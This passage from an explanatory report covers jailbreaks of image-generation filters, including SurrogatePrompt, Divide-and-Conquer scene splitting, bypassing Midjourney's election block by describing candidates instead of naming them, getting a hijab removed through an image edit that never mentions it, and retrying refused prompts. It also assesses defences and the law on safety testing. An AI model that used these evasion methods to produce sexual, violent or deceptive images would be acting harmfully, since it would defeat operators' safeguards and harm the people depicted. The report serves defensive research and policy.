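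Li, Kharlapenko, Yang, Mustafa, Ying, Xie and their colleagues did not test SurrogatePrompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues also left out Midjourney, because it has no public programming interface suitable for controlled tests. Their September 2026 survey lists SurrogatePrompt among earlier attacks that have no reported success rate on DALL·E 3. The closest available evidence is therefore from PGJ on OpenAI's services. PGJ scored 0% on DALL·E 3 by human review and between 2% and 22% on GPT-Image-2 by automatic classifiers, depending on the classifier and the number of pictures per prompt.

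## How Midjourney and Stability AI responded, and which defences address the flaw

### What the companies replied

Ba and colleagues told Midjourney about the weakness on 31 August 2023 and made their method public within a month. They told Stability AI about the problem in DreamStudio on 25 March 2024, about six months after the first version of the paper went online. Both companies agreed that the researchers could disclose the findings, and the final paper reprints a letter from each. The paper does not mention a report to OpenAI, although the attack partly worked on DALL·E 2.

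Midjourney replied in a two-sentence letter, thanking the researchers and saying that it was constantly improving its filtering and had "taken these results under advisement". It did not confirm that the prompts worked or promise to change anything. Stability AI's staff had reproduced the problem, and the company wrote that it would deploy a fix "in the near future", but did not describe the fix.

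In the final paper, Ba and colleagues write that their testing led to the risks from their specific prompts being "significantly mitigated" in Midjourney 6 and the latest DreamStudio. They don't report how many prompts they retried or how many still worked. It is also unclear what had changed. Version 6 was a new image model, and an old prompt can stop working simply because a new model draws it differently. The sexual prompts had similarly become less effective in version 5.2, until the researchers brought the explicit pictures back with a small addition to the wording.

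### Blocking prompts and closing the weakness

Blocking the reported prompts would leave the filter–generator gap open. To find out whether a fix goes further, someone has to try new prompts.

Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, did this on Midjourney 6 using their scene-splitting attack, Divide-and-Conquer. Midjourney had refused all the original requests but accepted 16 of the 25 rewritten prompts (64%). Acceptance ranged from two of the five erotic prompts to four of the five violent ones. Deng and Chen then took the five successful prompts whose pictures best matched the original requests and submitted each ten more times. Midjourney accepted 84% of these attempts.

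With only 25 prompts, the true bypass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. The test also used a different attack, so it does not contradict the claim that Midjourney 6 resisted the SurrogatePrompt prompts. But it is good evidence that the new version still accepted many reworded forbidden requests. The repeated attempts also showed that the filter sometimes accepted and sometimes refused exactly the same text, so an attacker can try a refused prompt again.

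OpenAI had the same problem in 2026. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent pictures by slightly altering a widely known prompt template. OpenAI added safeguards against such requests, but Mindgard's researchers then found other ways to get past them.

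### The election block

In March 2024, shortly after the Center for Countering Digital Hate published its first test of election pictures, Midjourney began blocking images of the two main US presidential candidates. Holz told users that the block was temporary and that "this moderation stuff is kind of hard". Midjourney's website listed only 11 employees at the time.

The block stopped even harmless images. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that when the Associated Press tested it by requesting a friendly scene with both candidates, Midjourney returned a warning about a banned prompt. A second attempt triggered an abuse alert. Users had been making whimsical pictures of the same two people only days earlier. In effect, Midjourney had gone back to banning names, which its AI moderator was supposed to make unnecessary.

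The campaign group tested Midjourney again that June, this time requesting misleading pictures of six political leaders (the two American candidates and four Europeans). Midjourney failed in 40% of all the tests, which is the rate the news agency AFP reported. It failed in 50% of the tests involving the two American candidates, which is the rate in the headline of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024).

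Midjourney therefore failed in fewer than 40% of the tests on the European leaders (35%, if the group ran equally many tests for each leader). Its failure rate was higher for the two Americans it had promised to protect than for the four leaders it had not mentioned. The image model may have drawn the Americans more convincingly, since it had probably learned from more photographs of them, so the difference doesn't show that the block made things worse. But the testers clearly could get past the block, sometimes with a trivial change to the text and sometimes by simply substituting a description of a candidate's appearance for the name.

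The overall failure rate was lower than the 65% in March, but the March test also covered pictures about voting, so the difference does not measure improvement. The comparison with ChatGPT is more useful because the group tested both services in June. ChatGPT failed in only 3.3% of tests, so much tighter control of political pictures was possible at the time.

### Midjourney's rules and version 8

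In June 2026, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibited gore, adult content, pictures meant to influence an election, and images of real people that could be used to harass or defame them. A September 2026 copy on the tracker ConductAtlas, titled *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, still prohibited gore and adult content.

Midjourney warns users that a request "not being automatically blocked does not necessarily mean that it is allowed", so someone who gets past the filter can still lose their account. The company also acknowledges that prompts occasionally produce forbidden content by accident and asks users to delete such pictures themselves.

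It is harder to establish how well the current filters work, because independent researchers do not appear to have published a test of version 8, and Midjourney's ban on automated use makes a large one difficult. The service has also become harder to moderate. gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Midjourney opened a test version of its 8.2 editing model to all users, who can supply up to four reference pictures and describe changes in ordinary language.

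Image editing gives an attacker another way to leave the sensitive part out of the text, because the picture supplies some of the request. In a Guardian test described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), Google's Gemini refused to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, but then produced a picture of her without it when the request did not mention the hijab. A filter has to analyse the picture and the instruction together to predict such a result.

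### Checking the finished picture

The most direct answer to substitution is to check what the model has drawn, since the attacker's choice of words then matters much less.

Ba and colleagues propose such a check but note that it would make users wait longer and might restrict their creative freedom. Deng and Chen add that analysing pictures takes more resources than analysing text. The delay is a weaker objection now than in 2023. McDowell reports that Runway's safety check for live video takes less than half a second on average. Unlike a live video service, a service that makes still pictures can also hold each one back until the check has finished.

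Accuracy is the more serious problem. DreamStudio already checked its finished pictures when Ba and colleagues tested it, but some pornographic pictures of political figures got past its filter, even though the filter was aimed mainly at pornography. An image filter also does little to stop political deception, because a fake photograph of a handshake looks as harmless as a real one. To deal with those pictures, the operator would need to recognise the people shown and decide whether to allow realistic images of them at all.

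### Comparing requests with harmful pictures

The researchers' second proposal is to build the prompt filter from pictures. The operator first collects harmful images and converts each one to an embedding, using a model such as CLIP that places texts and pictures in the same space. When a prompt arrives, the operator converts that too and measures how close it lies to each of the stored pictures. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

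cos(p, h) = (p · h) / (‖p‖ ‖h‖)

Here p is the embedding of the prompt and h is the embedding of a harmful picture. Their similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, meaning the prompt and the picture have nothing obvious in common. The service refuses the prompt if its similarity to any stored picture exceeds a chosen threshold. The operator can instead train a classifier on the stored embeddings.

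On the service that forbids elephants, this filter might catch the request for a temple procession in Kerala, because CLIP may place the sentence near photographs of decorated elephants. The proposal is therefore better suited to the gap between the filter and the generator than a longer list of banned phrases.

Setting the threshold is difficult, though. Deng and Chen measured the similarity between 100 harmless prompts and the pictures made from them, and the average was only 0.274, so the threshold has to separate harmful from harmless requests within a narrow range. A low threshold would refuse many harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a street festival, while a high one would let harmful requests through.

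Ba and colleagues did not test the idea. They point out that CLIP may associate a prompt with different pictures from those the service's own model would generate, which would leave the same gap between CLIP and the image model. An attacker could also download CLIP and test prompts on it privately.

Deng and Chen tried a less resource-intensive defence that summarises a long prompt before checking it, to recombine a scene that was split into harmless parts. In their informal tests, more than 95% of the summarised attack prompts still passed.

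### Why false alarms limit every filter

An operator can make any filter catch more harmful requests by making it stricter, but it will then also refuse more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate on harmless requests produces many wrongful refusals.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration.

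| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,880 | 979,120 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 blocked requests, about 4%, are harmful, so the service blocks about 22 harmless requests for every harmful one. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% increases the harmful share only to 4.7%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% increases it to 47%.

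Adding a check on the finished pictures that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones would cut the number of harmful pictures reaching users from 100 to 20. It would also add about 9,800 wrongful refusals and require analysing 979,120 pictures. The example also assumes that the image filter works as well on the 100 pictures that got past the prompt filter as on any others. The DreamStudio case suggests that this may be optimistic, because an odd prompt can produce an odd picture that the image filter also misjudges.

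An operator can reduce the harm by considering a user's history. Someone searching for a substitute that works will often get several refusals first, whereas most wrongly blocked users will get one and move on. Midjourney's escalating warnings follow this approach, and Runway suspends users who repeatedly break its rules. It is less useful against an attacker who already has a working prompt, since they may never trigger a refusal.

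### Removing material from training data

A service can also try to make the image model unable to draw forbidden subjects. This is the only one of these defences that still works when every filter has failed, and it probably explains why the politicians were missing from DALL·E 2's pictures. It suits subjects the operator can do without, such as the faces of particular people, but it suits violence less well because a model that cannot draw weapons or injuries also cannot illustrate a history lesson or a crime novel.

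Removal from the training data also has to be very thorough. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results from Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a particular concept, but the model could still draw that concept in combination with another. A company that discovers this after training has to retrain the model or go back to relying on filters.

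None of these measures fixes the flaw on its own. Checking finished pictures is probably the best first step against nudity and gore, and removing faces from the training data is probably the best first step against fake pictures of politicians.

### The ethics of the study

An ethics board at Zhejiang University approved the experiments. The researchers blurred the unsafe pictures in their paper, and two of them did the labelling themselves so that volunteers would not have to look at disturbing images. They reported that about 3 of the 500 images in one test might have been child sexual abuse material, which they did not show.

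The researchers' decision to print working prompts is harder to defend. Exact prompts let others check the results, and by the time of the conference the companies had agreed to disclosure and, according to the paper, had largely dealt with the prompts. But Midjourney had less than a month's notice before the method first became public, and it had not promised a fix. Readers could have understood the method from a description and a few harmless examples, and the researchers could have given the full prompts to other scientists on request. Printing them mainly saved effort for anyone who wanted to misuse them. Publishing working prompts is common in this field, however, and Deng and Chen also released some of theirs.

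### The law on testing for abuse images

Approval from a university's ethics board does not protect researchers from prosecution. The SurrogatePrompt team worked in China, but researchers in Britain or the United States who test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material risk breaking the law, because a successful test creates an illegal image.

In the UK, making or possessing such images is a crime even if they are AI-generated. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be criminally liable even for making them to test a model's safety. The government proposed a remedy on 12 November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) set out a "technology testing defence" that would also cover tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

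The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. According to a government memorandum to the UK Parliament, ministers may make regulations giving defences to people they have authorised to carry out tests. The intended candidates are AI developers and child protection charities. A university team testing in good faith would also need authorisation, and the defence will not apply to anyone until ministers make the regulations.

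The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. Most of the Act takes effect only when ministers appoint a date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the image-generator offence as not in force.

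US federal law has no equivalent defence. AI-generated abuse images are generally illegal there too, although the limits are less clear than in Britain. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on images involving no real child. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a later federal statute covers such images only if they meet the legal test for obscenity. This offers researchers little reassurance, because they can't be sure in advance what a model will produce during testing or how a court would classify it.

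Some states have acted. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal charges. Mithani reports that legal uncertainty already discourages testing. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-safety organisation Thorn, told her that his team would test more if they knew which parts were legally risky.

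Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour law to protect companies that test their models responsibly. To stop offenders from posing as testers, the law could cover only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude independent academics like the SurrogatePrompt team unless a company hired them. The Justice Department could offer quicker but less secure protection by promising not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith cybersecurity research in 2022.

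Newser reported that Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the New York Times in early 2026, after a scandal over xAI's Grok. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, from the same year, OpenAI asks state legislatures to create their own good-faith safe harbours.
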